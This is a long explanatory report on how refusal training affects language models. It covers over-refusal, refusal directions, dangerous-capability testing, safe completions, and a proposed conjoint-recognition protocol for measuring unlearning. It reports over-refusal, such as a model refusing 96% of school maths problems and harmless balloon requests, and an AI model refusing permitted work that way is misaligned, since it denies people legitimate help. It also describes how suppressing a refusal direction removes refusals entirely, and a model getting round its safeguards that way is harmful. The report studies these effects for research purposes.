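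| General version | 2.0% | 45.4% | 96.4% |

The model refused less often as the requests became less similar to the training examples. But all of these requests were harmless, so the result concerns over-refusal, the refusal of requests that a model should answer. It does not show that the model would have answered reworded harmful requests.

Refusal barely changed when the close paraphrase altered the words but kept the content, so the result does not show that refusal depends on exact wording. Refusal dropped substantially only when the rewriting removed the cabinet and other specific details. The model seems to have learned to refuse a kind of situation without attending enough to the harmful intent. This resembles how a person who has studied a list of trees may falsely recognize "maple" as one of them.

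Over-refusal can spread far beyond harmful requests. The same Llama model refused 96% of a set of school mathematics problems when ordinary instructions made up the harmless part of its training data. It refused 1% when Xue and colleagues instead used about 250 harmless remnants with helpful answers. A refusal rate is therefore weak evidence of whether a model can do the mathematics. But with the remnants, unsafe replies on one test of harmful requests rose from 1.4% to 8.0%.

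### How the training answers affect what a model attends to

The refusals a model learns from partly determine whether it relies on risky words or on the meaning of a request. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split each training refusal into a stock statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and an explanation of why the request is harmful. They trained models on different combinations of these parts, using the same 256 harmful requests.

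After training on both parts, Llama-3.1-8B refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. After training on explanations alone, it gave instructions for the balloon but still declined to explain how to blow up a house. On a wider set of harmless requests that sound harmful, the share it answered rose from 39% to 71%, and to 80% when the explanations named the particular action requested. The explanation-only model's compliance with openly harmful requests stayed at 2% on one test and rose from 2% to 6% on another.

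Kim and Kim also checked which words most influenced the model's first token on 79 of the harmless requests. After training on explanations alone, the most influential words were relevant to the request's meaning in 78 cases. After training that included the stock statement, they were relevant in seven, and isolated risky words had the most influence in 48.

The false refusals may come mainly from the fixed opening rather than the apology itself. When every explanation started with "Thank you for asking!", the model still answered only 44% of the harmless requests. A fixed opening apparently lets the model learn a shortcut from certain words to a certain kind of reply. Kim and Kim also tested adding the stock statement only to training answers about requests containing "shoot". The model then answered 72% of harmless requests containing that word, down from 88%, while its results for "drug"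 and "steal" did not change.

### Evidence that refusal generalises by meaning

Translation changes nearly all the words in a request but keeps the meaning, so it is a good test of whether refusal depends on particular words. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) found that a refusal direction calculated in one language also controls refusal in others. This would be hard to explain if models had learned only a list of forbidden English words. However, Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, found that the strength of this transfer varies between languages, so a model's refusals are not based on one fully shared idea of harm.

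Refusal may also depend on only a narrow part of the meaning. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, swapped parts of a model's moral representation between 42 pairs of matched requests. Swapping more of the representation changed the model's moral judgements more, but the effect on its refusals levelled off at about that of a single harm signal. This result comes from OLMo-3. Llama's refusals appeared to depend on broader moral content.

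Refusal therefore generalises beyond exact wording, but often from a rough impression that a request is dangerous. That impression can come from the subject, a harmful intention or one alarming word. To tell these sources apart, testers need both paraphrases that keep the meaning and requests that share words but differ in meaning, such as those about the balloon and the house.

### Signs that the knowledge remains

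Comparisons of models before and after training suggest that refusal is mostly added on top of existing knowledge. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) located the activations a model uses to judge simple facts. The researchers gave the model a false statement, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", and replaced its activations one at a time with the corresponding ones from a true statement about Paris. If the model became more likely to answer "true", the replaced activation carried relevant information.

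The resulting maps were almost the same before and after post-training, the stage that includes refusal training, with correlations of about 0.98 or higher in Llama-3.1-8B. The maps are coarse, and similar prompts would produce some of this agreement. Du and colleagues found stronger evidence when they inserted activations from the original model into the post-trained one. The activations nearly always still worked, so the post-trained model could evidently still use the old representations of facts. The refusal direction, however, changed considerably.

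Reblitz-Richardson found the same contrast in OLMo-3. The model's moral representation formed during pretraining and survived later training with one moderate shift. The final refusal direction had a similarity of only 0.155 to the closest equivalent in the base model, so post-training had largely created it. Suppressing the refusal direction cut refusals from 25% of test requests to none, while the model's moral judgement score hardly changed (0.73 against 0.75).

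Neither study tested hazardous knowledge, and refusal training can affect other abilities. On 200 general-knowledge questions, Nguyen and colleagues' Gemma models scored 53–55% after supervised training but 40–44% after reasoning training. But a drop like this is a side effect that the training does not direct at dangerous facts.

### How developers measure dangerous capabilities

Refusals can be circumvented, so developers need to know what a model could do without them. In their system cards, which report a model's safety tests, they treat the underlying abilities as still present. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* card from June 2026 describes one model released in two forms that differ in what they allow users to do. Fable 5 has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted.

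To test whether Mythos 5.1 could run an influence campaign, Anthropic used a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual training to refuse. Anthropic also found that safety instructions in the prompt improved how the ordinary model handled harmful requests. Such instructions can only change whether and how the model uses its knowledge.

OpenAI adjusted a recent model's scores for refusals. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), quoted in the commentary *GPT-6 Astra*, warns that refusals and partial answers can make scores underestimate a model's abilities. The commentary suggests that a few large increases in the biology scores are probably artefacts of the adjustment.

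It is difficult to adjust a model's score for refusals. Suppose a model refuses 30 of 100 questions and answers 56 of the other 70 correctly. It scores 56% if refusals count as wrong answers and 80% if they are left out, but the refused questions may be harder or easier than the rest. Its true score could be anywhere from 56% to 86%, depending on how many of the refused questions it could have answered correctly. Testing a version of the model that does not refuse avoids most of this uncertainty, provided its training has not changed its abilities in other ways.

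### Safe completions

A model that can only answer or refuse handles some questions badly, because the same question about a virus may come from a student or from someone planning harm. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's alternative, which depends more on whether the reply is safe than on the user's apparent intention. The model may answer fully, give only general information, or decline and suggest something safer.

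During reinforcement learning, each reply receives the reward

$$\text{reward} = h \times s$$

where h is how helpful the reply is and s is how well it follows the safety policy, both from 0 to 1. For a question about a dangerous procedure, a detailed answer might score 1 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A bare refusal might score 0.1 and 1, which gives the same reward. A general explanation that scores 0.6 and 1 would do much better than either. (These scores are illustrative.)

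The policy allows high-level information but rules out replies that would make harmful action substantially easier. For example, the model may give a broad overview of car thieves' well-known methods, but not working instructions. In terms of the three levels of content introduced earlier, safe completion allows the general point and withholds some specific facts, many of them exact quantities and steps.

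The policy only roughly follows the line between gist and detail. It also counts "ideation", or helping someone come up with harmful ideas, as making harm easier. If a user states a clear intention to cause harm, the model should refuse to give even general information.

OpenAI compared a safe-completion version and a refusal version of a model, which differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers judged 90% of the safe-completion version's replies to be safe, compared with 87% of the refusal version's. They found the safe-completion reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal version's reply more helpful in 30%. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, the two versions were about equally safe, but the safe-completion version was more helpful by roughly half a point on a four-point scale.

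GPT-5's failures also tended to be less serious than those of o3, an earlier model trained to refuse. Among the unsafe replies to the biology prompts, 14.7% of GPT-5's carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The models differ in many ways besides safe completion, so it may account for only part of this gap. These figures also measure what the models write rather than what they know, and a model may well need to know which details are dangerous in order to withhold them.

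Safe completion remains part of OpenAI's approach. Its *Safety overview* of GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at safely completing unsafe requests and at avoiding unnecessary refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a broader move in research from bare refusals towards explanations and safer alternatives.

### Is the gist or the detail hazardous?

Safe completion assumes that for many hazards, only the detail is dangerous, not the gist. Yuan and colleagues argue that in biology, how much a reply helps an attacker depends directly on how detailed and practical it is. Anyone can learn from a textbook that some viruses spread through the air, but knowing this does not enable them to make one. If the assumption is right, a model that has lost the specialised details but can still explain the subject has not failed an unlearning test.

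The main reply is that a capable model or user may be able to fill in the missing detail. An expert may need little more than a general outline, and a strong model might work out many of the steps from ordinary scientific knowledge. As models improve, less of the detail may need to come from any particular source.

The strength of this point depends on the kind of detail. As with filtered training data, a model can rebuild hacking skills from general knowledge more easily than specialised findings in virology. According to the commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, evaluators agreed that Mythos 5.1 could do most steps of the biological work they considered but still left narrow gaps. This supports both sides to some extent, because the model could supply much of the detail, but its broad knowledge did not let it supply all of it. A specialist might be able to close the gaps that a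 beginner could not.

The idea itself can also be the hazard. If a way to cause harm is easy to carry out but few people have thought of it, a one-sentence summary may be worse than pages of technical detail about a well-known method. OpenAI recognises this possibility by including ideation in its policy.

The disagreement is partly empirical. Researchers could give one group of people or models no explanation, another a general explanation without the sensitive details, and a third the full explanation, then compare the groups' progress on a safe substitute task. If the general explanation helped nearly as much as the full one, withholding detail would offer little protection. The results would probably differ between novices and experts, and between biology and hacking, so a developer would have to decide for each hazard whether retaining the gist counts as a failure.

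## How conjoint recognition separates verbatim from gist memory

A developer who has decided whether retained gist counts as a failure still needs a way to measure gist separately from wording. Psychologists use conjoint recognition to do this in people, combining a memory test with a statistical model. Brainerd, Reyna and Mojardin (1999) introduced the original version in *Conjoint Recognition*.

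### Why "have you seen this?" is not enough

Suppose a person studies a list that includes "couch", and an experimenter later asks whether "couch" was on it. The person may say yes because they remember the word, because they remember that the list mentioned something of that kind, or because they guess. Let V be the probability that they retrieve the verbatim trace, G the probability that they retrieve the gist when verbatim retrieval fails, and b the probability that they guess yes when both fail. Then

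$$P(\text{yes}) = V + (1-V)G + (1-V)(1-G)b = 1-(1-V)(1-G)(1-b)$$

Swapping V and G does not change the result. With b at 0.1, someone with V = 0.8 and G = 0.1 says yes to 83.8% of studied words, and so does someone with V = 0.1 and G = 0.8. The first person remembers mostly wording and the second mostly meaning, but testing them on more studied words would never tell them apart.

Adding similar new words, such as "sofa", helps only partly, because someone who rejects "sofa" may remember the list's wording well or not remember the list at all.

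### Three instructions for the same test

In the original design, three groups study the same list and take a test containing studied words, similar new words and unrelated new words. One group has to accept only the studied words, another only the similar new ones, and the third both. Brainerd, Gomes and Moran set out the responses that different kinds of memory should produce in *The Two Recollections* (2014).

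| Test word and what the person retrieves | Accept only studied | Accept only similar | Accept both |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Couch", verbatim trace | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Couch", gist only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Sofa", verbatim trace of "couch" | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Sofa", gist only | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A person who remembers the word "couch" accepts it under the first instruction and rejects it under the second, while a person who has only the gist accepts it under both. So if people guess equally often under the two instructions, V is the first acceptance rate minus the second. The two people in the earlier example would both accept 83.8% of studied words under the first instruction, but under the second they would accept 3.8% and 73.8%. The differences are 0.8 and 0.1, which are their correct values of V.

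People may guess more under one instruction than another, so the model estimates a separate guessing rate for each group from that group's answers to unrelated words.

The model assumes that someone with only the gist would accept "couch" whichever kind of word the experimenter asks for, because people attribute the feeling of similarity to whatever the instruction mentions. The original evidence for this attribution was indirect. Stahl and Klauer (2008), in *A Simplified Conjoint Recognition Paradigm*, designed a version that does not need the assumption.

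They also wanted a test that needed fewer people, since the original requires three groups for every condition. Some of their students had struggled with the instruction to accept only similar words, although other researchers had used the method with children as young as five.

### One question with three answers

In the simplified version, everyone takes the same test and labels each word "studied", "similar" or "new". For a studied word, the probabilities of the three answers are

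$$P(\text{“studied”}) = V + (1-V)Ga + (1-V)(1-G)ba$$

$$P(\text{“similar”}) = (1-V)G(1-a) + (1-V)(1-G)b(1-a)$$

$$P(\text{“new”}) = (1-V)(1-G)(1-b)$$

V and G mean the same as before, but b is now the probability of guessing that a word is either studied or similar. The new parameter, a, is the probability of choosing "studied" over "similar" when the person has no verbatim memory to decide between them.

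Similar words have their own values of V and G. Their equations have the same form, except that verbatim retrieval leads to the answer "similar", because the person remembers the studied word and sees that this one is different. For unrelated words, people have nothing to retrieve, so they answer "studied" with probability ba, "similar" with probability b(1 − a) and "new" with probability 1 − b.

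Obidziński and Nieznański (2017), in *False memory for orthographically versus semantically similar words in adolescents with dyslexia*, used this version with 71 high-school students. One test paired words by meaning, such as "sofa" and "couch", and another by spelling, such as "sofa" and "soda". In both tests, students with dyslexia were less likely than the others to retrieve a verbatim memory of a studied word when they saw a similar one.

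### Recovering V and G by hand

The table gives the answers to studied words for three people, all with a = 0.5 and b = 0.1.

| Memory for studied words | "Studied" | "Similar" | "New" |
|---|---|---|---|
| V = 0.8, G = 0.8 | 0.882 | 0.082 | 0.036 |
| V = 0.1, G = 0.8 | 0.469 | 0.369 | 0.162 |
| V = 0.8, G = 0.1 | 0.819 | 0.019 | 0.162 |

An experimenter sees only the answers and has to infer verbatim and gist memory from them. For the second person, the calculation starts with the unrelated words, which the person calls "studied" 5% of the time, "similar" 5% and "new" 90%.

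1. The guessing rate b is 1 − 0.90 = 0.1.
2. The preference for "studied" is a = 0.05/(0.05 + 0.05) = 0.5.
3. Any "similar" answer to a studied word must have come without verbatim retrieval. For each such answer, the person also gives a/(1 − a) "studied" answers without verbatim retrieval, which is one for one here. Removing these leaves V = 0.469 − 0.369 = 0.1.
4. A "new" answer requires verbatim retrieval, gist retrieval and guessing all to fail, so 0.162 = (1 − 0.1)(1 − G)(1 − 0.1). That makes 1 − G equal to 0.2 and G equal to 0.8.

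The hit rate, the share of studied words that a person calls "studied", falls from 88.2% for the first person to 46.9% for the second, although the second person's gist memory is intact. Someone who looked only at hits might conclude that half the memory had gone. The third person, who has lost most of the gist instead, still has a hit rate of 81.9%.

The second and third people call the same share of studied words "new", so a yes-or-no test cannot distinguish them. The difference shows in how they divide their other answers between "studied" and "similar".

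Applying the same arithmetic to real answers shows how uncertain the estimate of G can be. In one of Stahl and Klauer's experiments, 20 people studied some words once and others twice. Of 100 answers to words studied once, 80 were "studied", 11 "similar" and 9 "new". For words studied twice, the numbers were 96, 3 and 1. The estimate of V rose from 0.78 to 0.95 and that of G from 0.51 to 0.74, but Stahl and Klauer reported no significant effect on gist.

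They had little chance of finding one, because G applies only when verbatim retrieval fails, and only four answers for the repeated words were anything other than "studied". The 95% confidence interval for G ran from 0.27 to 1. Brainerd and colleagues describe the same weakness in the original version of the model, where estimates of later processes become unreliable when earlier ones often succeed.

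### Six parameters and six free probabilities

Each kind of word has three possible answers whose probabilities add up to 1, so only two of those probabilities are free to vary. The three kinds of word therefore give six free probabilities. The simplified model also has six parameters: a, b, and separate values of V and G for studied and similar words.

Stahl and Klauer prove that the basic model is identifiable, meaning that at most one set of parameter values can produce any given set of probabilities, except in extreme cases where some probabilities are 0 or 1. But estimating the parameters uses up all the data, leaving almost nothing to test the model with. The only checks are four inequalities that the data must satisfy to keep V and G from falling below zero. One requires people to favour "studied" over "similar" at least as strongly for studied words as for unrelated ones. Data from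 six experiments violated six of 56 such inequalities, none significantly.

Identifiability becomes a problem when researchers add a seventh parameter, most often for phantom recollection, the vivid memory of an item that never appeared. Six equations cannot determine seven unknowns. Researchers have several ways round this:

- **Set V for similar words to zero.** This frees a parameter, but it assumes that nobody rejects "sofa" by remembering "couch".
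- **Add another condition.** If a change to the test affects guessing but not memory, researchers can hold V and G constant across the two conditions and use the extra answers to estimate something else.
- **Ask a follow-up question.** After a "studied" answer, the experimenter can ask whether the person remembers seeing the word or just knows that it was there.
- **Return to the three instructions, but give all of them to the same people.** A different question accompanies each test word. This provides nine acceptance rates from one group, although people may change strategy from question to question.

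Some researchers instead use a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates values for individuals and the group together. They can also compare the answers the model predicts with those people gave. The original version, in its fullest form, also has as many parameters as acceptance rates, nine of each, so researchers usually assume equal guessing rates under two of the instructions.

A model that can fit almost any answers can fit well even when one of its assumptions is wrong. The basic version uses the same value of a for people who have the gist and people who are guessing entirely. Liu and Brainerd allowed two values when they reanalysed a study of picture memory by Greene and colleagues. In its three experiments, people chose "studied" over "similar" 63–73% of the time when they had the gist, but 24–31% of the time when they were guessing entirely.

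Suppose the true values of a are 0.7 and 0.3 for the second person in the worked example. That person would call 60.9% of studied words "studied" and 22.9% "similar". The hand calculation takes a from the unrelated words, so it would use 0.3 throughout and give a V of 0.51, five times the true value. The usual error is probably smaller. When Liu and Brainerd refitted the data from many studies with a single a, none of the average estimates changed by more than 0.04, though errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average.

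The fit also cannot settle whether wording and gist are the right things to measure. Stahl and Klauer show that their model predicts exactly the same answers as a mathematically equivalent one from research on source monitoring, which divides memory into recognising an item and knowing where it came from. In that model, the first person in the worked example recognises 96% of studied words and knows the source of 83% of those, while the second recognises 82% and knows the source of 12% of those.

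### Which changes move V and which move G

The evidence for V and G therefore comes from experiments that should change one and not the other. Stahl and Klauer had people study either one or four members of a category, such as tools, and tested them a day later. Studying four members instead of one raised G from 0.33 to 0.76 for studied words and from 0.35 to 0.87 for similar ones, with no significant change in V. Repeating a word raised V, as described above. In the source-monitoring version of the model, repetition changed different combinations of parameters in two similar experiments, which is harder to explain.

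Liu and Brainerd (2026) looked for the same patterns across studies that used the simplified version. They found 26 articles with 176 experimental conditions and refitted all the data with the same basic model. The table shows the average estimates before and after each change.

| Change | V, studied items | V, similar items | G, studied items | G, similar items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger to older adults | 0.57 → 0.43 | 0.19 → 0.11 | 0.53 → 0.55 | 0.56 → 0.55 |
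| Test after seconds to test after minutes | 0.73 → 0.44 | 0.19 → 0.08 | 0.65 → 0.46 | 0.81 → 0.60 |
| Test after minutes to test after 12 hours or more | 0.46 → 0.28 | 0.01 → 0.00 | 0.39 → 0.32 | 0.57 → 0.42 |
| Studied once to studied repeatedly | 0.63 → 0.73 | 0.12 → 0.19 | 0.38 → 0.50 | 0.38 → 0.42 |
| Full to divided attention | 0.58 → 0.47 | 0.12 → 0.01 | 0.50 → 0.47 | 0.69 → 0.60 |
| Shortest to longest study time | 0.26 → 0.59 | 0.01 → 0.07 | 0.41 → 0.52 | 0.55 → 0.67 |
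| Weak to strong shared meaning | 0.64 → 0.65 | 0.12 → 0.17 | 0.30 → 0.58 | 0.22 → 0.67 |

V and G separate most clearly when age or shared meaning varies. Older adults have lower V than younger adults but about the same G, while giving the items a stronger common meaning raises G without changing V for studied items. Both results would be hard to explain with a single memory strength.

The other changes affect both measures to some extent. Between a few minutes and 12 hours or more, V for studied items fell by 39% of its starting value and G by 18%, which fits the theory's claim that memory for wording fades faster than memory for meaning. But this comparison has only two conditions at each delay.

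The evidence from repetition is less convincing than Liu and Brainerd suggest. They conclude that repetition raised V for studied items much more than G, but in their averages G rose by 0.12 and V by 0.10. They base their conclusion on the three individual studies. All three found a reliable increase in V, while only one found an increase in G, and that was for similar items.

G may also measure something broader than meaning. Nieznański, Ford and Obidziński (2023), in *Representation of shared surface information and false memory*, tested people on abstract shapes chosen not to resemble any animal or object. People still falsely recognised new shapes that looked like the studied ones, and the model attributed some of these errors to gist. Either gist includes visual patterns or G captures any feature that the studied and similar items share. The simplified and original versions also led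 to partly different conclusions about the effect of giving each category of pictures its own colour.

### Which estimates rise and fall together

Liu and Brainerd also used factor analysis, which looks for groups of measures that vary together. If the theory is right, the two values of V should form one group and the two values of G another. In 478 data sets from the original version, the corresponding measures grouped this way.

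In the simplified version, the results only partly matched expectations. The two values of *G* correlated at 0.71 across conditions and had little relation to either value of *V*. But the two values of *V* correlated at only 0.34. *V* for studied items grouped with *a* instead, with a correlation of −0.71, and *V* for similar items formed its own group. When Liu and Brainerd left *a* out of the analysis, the two values of *V* grouped together.

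The link between V and a has at least two plausible causes. First, the calculation of V subtracts an amount that grows with a, so a chance overestimate of a produces an underestimate of V. Second, people may guess sensibly. Someone who remembers most of the studied words clearly can infer that a word they remember only vaguely was probably not among them, and so choose "similar". Stahl and Klauer found that a varied between their experiments in the order this reasoning predicts.

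Liu and Brainerd analysed individual participants in two studies where V for similar items was reliably above zero. One study tested 146 people on words with similar spellings. V for studied items and V for similar items fell into the same group in 66% of the simulated estimates, while the two G values did so in 40%. In the other study, which tested 120 people on pictures, the two V values grouped together in 38% of estimates and the two G values in 82%. V for similar pictures grouped with the G values in 69%. Liu and Brainerd suggest that the results differ because the words were similar in spelling and the pictures in meaning. Their analyses support treating V for studied items as separate from G, but don't establish what V for similar items measures.

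### Why similar items are harder to reject

V for similar items measures recollection rejection, in which a person rejects "sofa" because they remember "couch". The simplified version seldom detects it. After refitting, the average estimate was 0.10, and 44% of the estimates were exactly zero. In the original version, 52 of 609 conditions (about 9%) gave zero.

The two sets of studies used different materials, so Liu and Brainerd also compared more similar conditions. With lists of associated words and no long delay, 31% of the estimates were zero in the simplified version and 12% in the original. With pictures, the gap was smaller (36% and 29%), and the original version had only 17 conditions.

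Liu and Brainerd infer that the three-answer format makes recollection rejection harder. They reason that a direct question about whether people studied "sofa", as in the original format, encourages them to search for a reason to say no, while choosing among three labels may not. Earlier work had found that people are more accurate when they should reject the description of a word than when they should accept it.

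Some of the zero estimates may come from the model rather than from memory. If people with only the gist favour "studied" more than people who are guessing, using one value of a for both lowers V for similar items and raises it for studied items. The share of zero estimates rose from 27% to 44% when Liu and Brainerd refitted the data with the basic model, although the move away from hierarchical methods could explain part of that increase. Using separate values of a does not solve the problem, since the picture study did so and still estimated V for similar items at 0.04 to 0.09.

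The simplified test can detect recollection rejection when the cue is strong enough. Stahl and Klauer tested some people on a studied word immediately before its synonym, and V for the synonyms was 0.72. When the synonym came first, V was 0.05. A low V in an ordinary test therefore does not mean that people have forgotten the wording, because a similar word may have failed to bring it back.

Liu and Brainerd propose testing whether the format is responsible by asking about the three labels one at a time. The experimenter would first ask whether the person studied the word, then, after a no, whether it was similar to a studied word, and finally whether it was new. The same equations would apply to the answers, so a higher V for similar items would suggest that the simultaneous choice was the cause.

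## Designing a test that scores wording and knowledge separately

The protocol below adapts conjoint recognition to a model whose developer has tried to remove some facts. It is a proposal, but most of its parts come from existing experiments.

### Deciding what must go and what must stay

Before any unlearning, the developer states what should happen at each level of content, as in these examples:

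| Request | Exact wording | Specific fact | General point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song lyrics | Remove | Keep | Keep |
| A home address | Remove | Remove | Depends on the request |
| Specialised virology | Remove | Remove | Keep |

### Writing the items

The test facts should be harmless, invented and hard to guess. *FAME* (Savelli, La Quatra and colleagues, 2025) is a good example. It has 1,000 fictional biographies, each with exactly 20 separate facts. Details such as birthplaces come from prepared lists, because a model asked to invent them keeps producing obvious ones. One version of the benchmark requires removing everything about a person, and another requires removing single facts while keeping others about the same person.

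Suppose one of the facts is that a woman called Orla Venn kept a town's flood records in a disused lighthouse. The tester writes four statements:

| | Lighthouse | Windmill |
|---|---|---|
| **First wording** | Orla Venn kept the town's flood records in a disused lighthouse. | Orla Venn kept the town's flood records in a disused windmill. |
| **Second wording** | The old lighthouse was where Orla Venn stored the town's records of flooding. | The old windmill was where Orla Venn stored the town's records of flooding. |

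A random draw determines which of the four statements goes into the training data, so the "windmill" version is true for about half of the facts. If the top left statement is drawn, the one below it is an unseen paraphrase, and the two on the right are similar false statements. A model trained on none of the four statements should prefer the true version half of the time on average, however natural or odd each one sounds.

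Each fact also needs:

- A question that requires an inference, such as "What would the town have lost if its old lighthouse had burned down?"
- A question about the general point, such as whether the town had trouble with flooding.
- An unrelated control that no model has seen, such as "Tomas Reyle repaired church organs in a converted barn."

*Erasing Without Remembering* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) suggests further variants, including using an alias for the person and reversing the direction of the question.

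### Crossing surface cues with meaning cues

The four statements vary wording and content independently, and the recall prompts should do the same. "Orla Venn kept the town's flood records in a disused" keeps both the trained wording and the trained meaning. "The place where Orla Venn stored the town's records of flooding was an old" keeps the meaning but changes most of the words. "Tomas Reyle kept the town's flood records in a disused" keeps most of the words but is about someone else, so a model that continues with "lighthouse" is probably responding to the wording.

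A name is also a surface cue, as RMU's dependence on the word "Challenger" showed. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) uses questions that identify the subject by a related property or event instead of by name. If the model also learned that Venn founded the town's museum, the tester could ask where the museum's founder kept the flood records. A wrong answer is informative only if the model still knows who founded the museum.

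Chauvet (2024), in *Memory GAPS*, tried a crossed design on a small Mistral model, using a word list in the prompt. The cues were copies of listed words, associated words, rhymes and unrelated words. For each type of cue, the model had either to say whether the cue was on the list or to recall a listed word related to it. When the list came earlier in the conversation, the model accepted 46% of listed words and 41% of unrelated ones, so its yes-or-no answers gave almost no information about which words were on the list.

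### Why asking the model is not enough

Conjoint recognition requires a person to remember something of the study session and try to report it. A language model can't reliably recall its training, and its developer may have trained it to deny having seen the material. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) lists "That hasn't been included in my training data" among its standard refusals. A model trained to give this reply will answer "new" regardless of what information it retains.

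Models may also have little access to the relevant information. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song and Mahowald, 2025) compared 21 open models' answers to questions about sentences with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. A model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a nearly identical model. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) cautions that this conclusion rests on null results, and that prompts may still be useful because they test something different from probabilities.

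*Beyond Math* (2024) is a precedent for changing the instructions, as the original version of conjoint recognition does. It asked models to identify characters from dialogue, either by direct memory or while avoiding direct memory of names and lines. Accuracy was usually lowest when models were told to avoid direct memory. This shows that the instruction affects the answers, but not that a model can choose which kind of memory to use.

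### Comparing probabilities instead

The probability a model assigns to each statement can substitute for a recognition judgement. In *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models*, Orhan (2023) trained 19 models on 600 new sentences and counted a sentence as recognised if the model had a lower loss on it than on an unseen sentence. The unseen sentence was unrelated, a paraphrase, or the same sentence with one word replaced by a synonym. After a single exposure, almost all the models were highly accurate with all three types of unseen sentence.

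The results for paraphrases and synonyms may partly reflect the materials, since the studied sentence was always the human original and the alternative always came from another language model. In *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, Nik Khah (2026) replaced one word in sentences from famous novels and compared a model's loss on the two versions. The original had the lower loss in more than 90% of pairs, and its tokens were about 1.5 times as probable on average. But the difference was equally large whether the sentence had appeared once or a hundred times in the training data, so it reflected the novelist's choice of words and not memory.

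Nik Khah ran the same sentence through two models and compared their losses, which largely cancels the effect of how natural the sentence is. The models came from different families and were trained on different data, and the remaining trace of exposure was faint (a rank correlation of about −0.08). The proposed protocol can use a closer comparison because its reference model differs from the original model only in the forget set. The protocol also needs facts that the original model has clearly learned, since a sentence that appears only a few times among billions may have no measurable effect.

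For a statement x, let s(x) be the average log probability per token under the model being tested, and s_ref(x) the same quantity under the reference model. The difference between them shows how much more familiar the statement is than it would be without the forget set:

$$d(x) = s(x) - s_{\text{ref}}(x)$$

The wording score W compares the trained sentence with its paraphrase, and the content score K compares the paraphrase with the false statement in the same new wording:

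$$W = d(\text{trained}) - d(\text{paraphrase}), \qquad K = d(\text{paraphrase}) - d(\text{false paraphrase})$$

Suppose the original model gives the trained lighthouse sentence an average log probability of −1.2 and the reference model gives it −3.2, so d is 2.0. If d is 0.9 for the paraphrase and 0 for the false paraphrase, then W is 1.1 and K is 0.9. If unlearning lowers d for the trained sentence to 0.9 and changes nothing else, W falls to zero because the model no longer favours the old wording, but K stays at 0.9 because it still favours the true paraphrase over the false one.

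A K below zero matters as well, since it shows that the model has learned to avoid the truth.

Outsiders who cannot see a model's probabilities can use multiple-choice questions instead. In *DE-COP*, Duarte, Zhao and colleagues (2024) asked models to identify a real passage from a book among three paraphrases of it. They compared the results with those for books published after the models' training, and tried all 24 orders of the options because models favour certain positions. On books that were probably in the training data, two closed models chose correctly about 73% of the time on average, while people did only slightly better than guessing on the same task.

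Claude separated old books from new ones better when it had written the paraphrases itself (an area under the curve of 0.948, where 0.5 is chance) than when ChatGPT had (0.884). Choosing at random which version to train on guards against this effect of authorship, because both wordings then come from the same source.

### What the substitute loses

W and K are differences in log probability, whereas V and G are the probabilities that a person retrieves a verbatim or a gist trace. W and K therefore do not estimate verbatim and gist retrieval, and a W of 1.1 with a K of 0.9 does not mean that the model has more verbatim memory than gist.

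The substitute also cannot detect recollection rejection or phantom recollection. A model may give "windmill" a low probability because it has stored "lighthouse", or because further training has made "windmill" less likely in general. Probabilities alone don't show which happened, although the unrelated controls help reveal general changes.

K also describes only the model's present state. It is close to the truth ratio, which compares the probabilities of paraphrased right answers and false ones. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) checked 20 unlearning measures on 30 models trained with a forget set and 30 trained without it. The truth ratio separated the two groups well, with an area under the curve of 0.947, but scored only 0.234 out of 1 for how well its results on an unlearned model held up after relearning. Extraction strength, which is based on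 how much of a text a model needs to see before it can complete the rest, scored 0.891 for separating the groups and 0.770 for holding up after relearning. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) found a similar contrast using more than 450 models. A good K score therefore needs to be confirmed by a relearning test.

### Free recall, recognition and use

The protocol includes three kinds of memory test. In the free recall test, the tester asks the model to state every fact it can about Orla Venn, then gives it the opening of the trained sentence to complete. In the recognition test, the tester compares the probabilities of the lighthouse and the windmill or asks the model to choose between them. In the use test, the tester sets a task where the fact is relevant but not requested, such as planning a research trip for a historian of the town's floods. If the model sends the historian to the lighthouse, it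 can still use the fact.

Orhan's results show why recall alone is too strict a test. After seeing sentences once, the models recognised them almost perfectly but could not complete them reliably. When one model then trained on news articles, its recall dropped steeply within about ten updates, which would look like rapid forgetting on a recall test, but its recognition of ordinary sentences held up much better.

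*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap in models trained from scratch on data with inserted texts. An 8-billion-parameter model's loss already showed that it had seen Wikipedia passages inserted four times, but exact reproduction showed a difference only at 16 copies.

The format of a test also affects the score. Some of the Hubble models were trained on questions from WinoGrande, a reasoning test. When Wei and colleagues presented those questions in a different format, the models did worse on them than on questions that weren't in their training data. Failure in one format is therefore weak evidence that a model has lost a fact.

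The scorer should check for the fact, not for overlapping words. *ReLearn* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes an unlearned model that gave a fictional woman's email address with one letter wrong. The answer's ROUGE-L score was only 0.09, which would normally count as successful forgetting. Partial answers should have a separate category, so that "somewhere on the coast" earns credit for the general point but not for naming the lighthouse.

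### Telling refusal, ignorance and error apart

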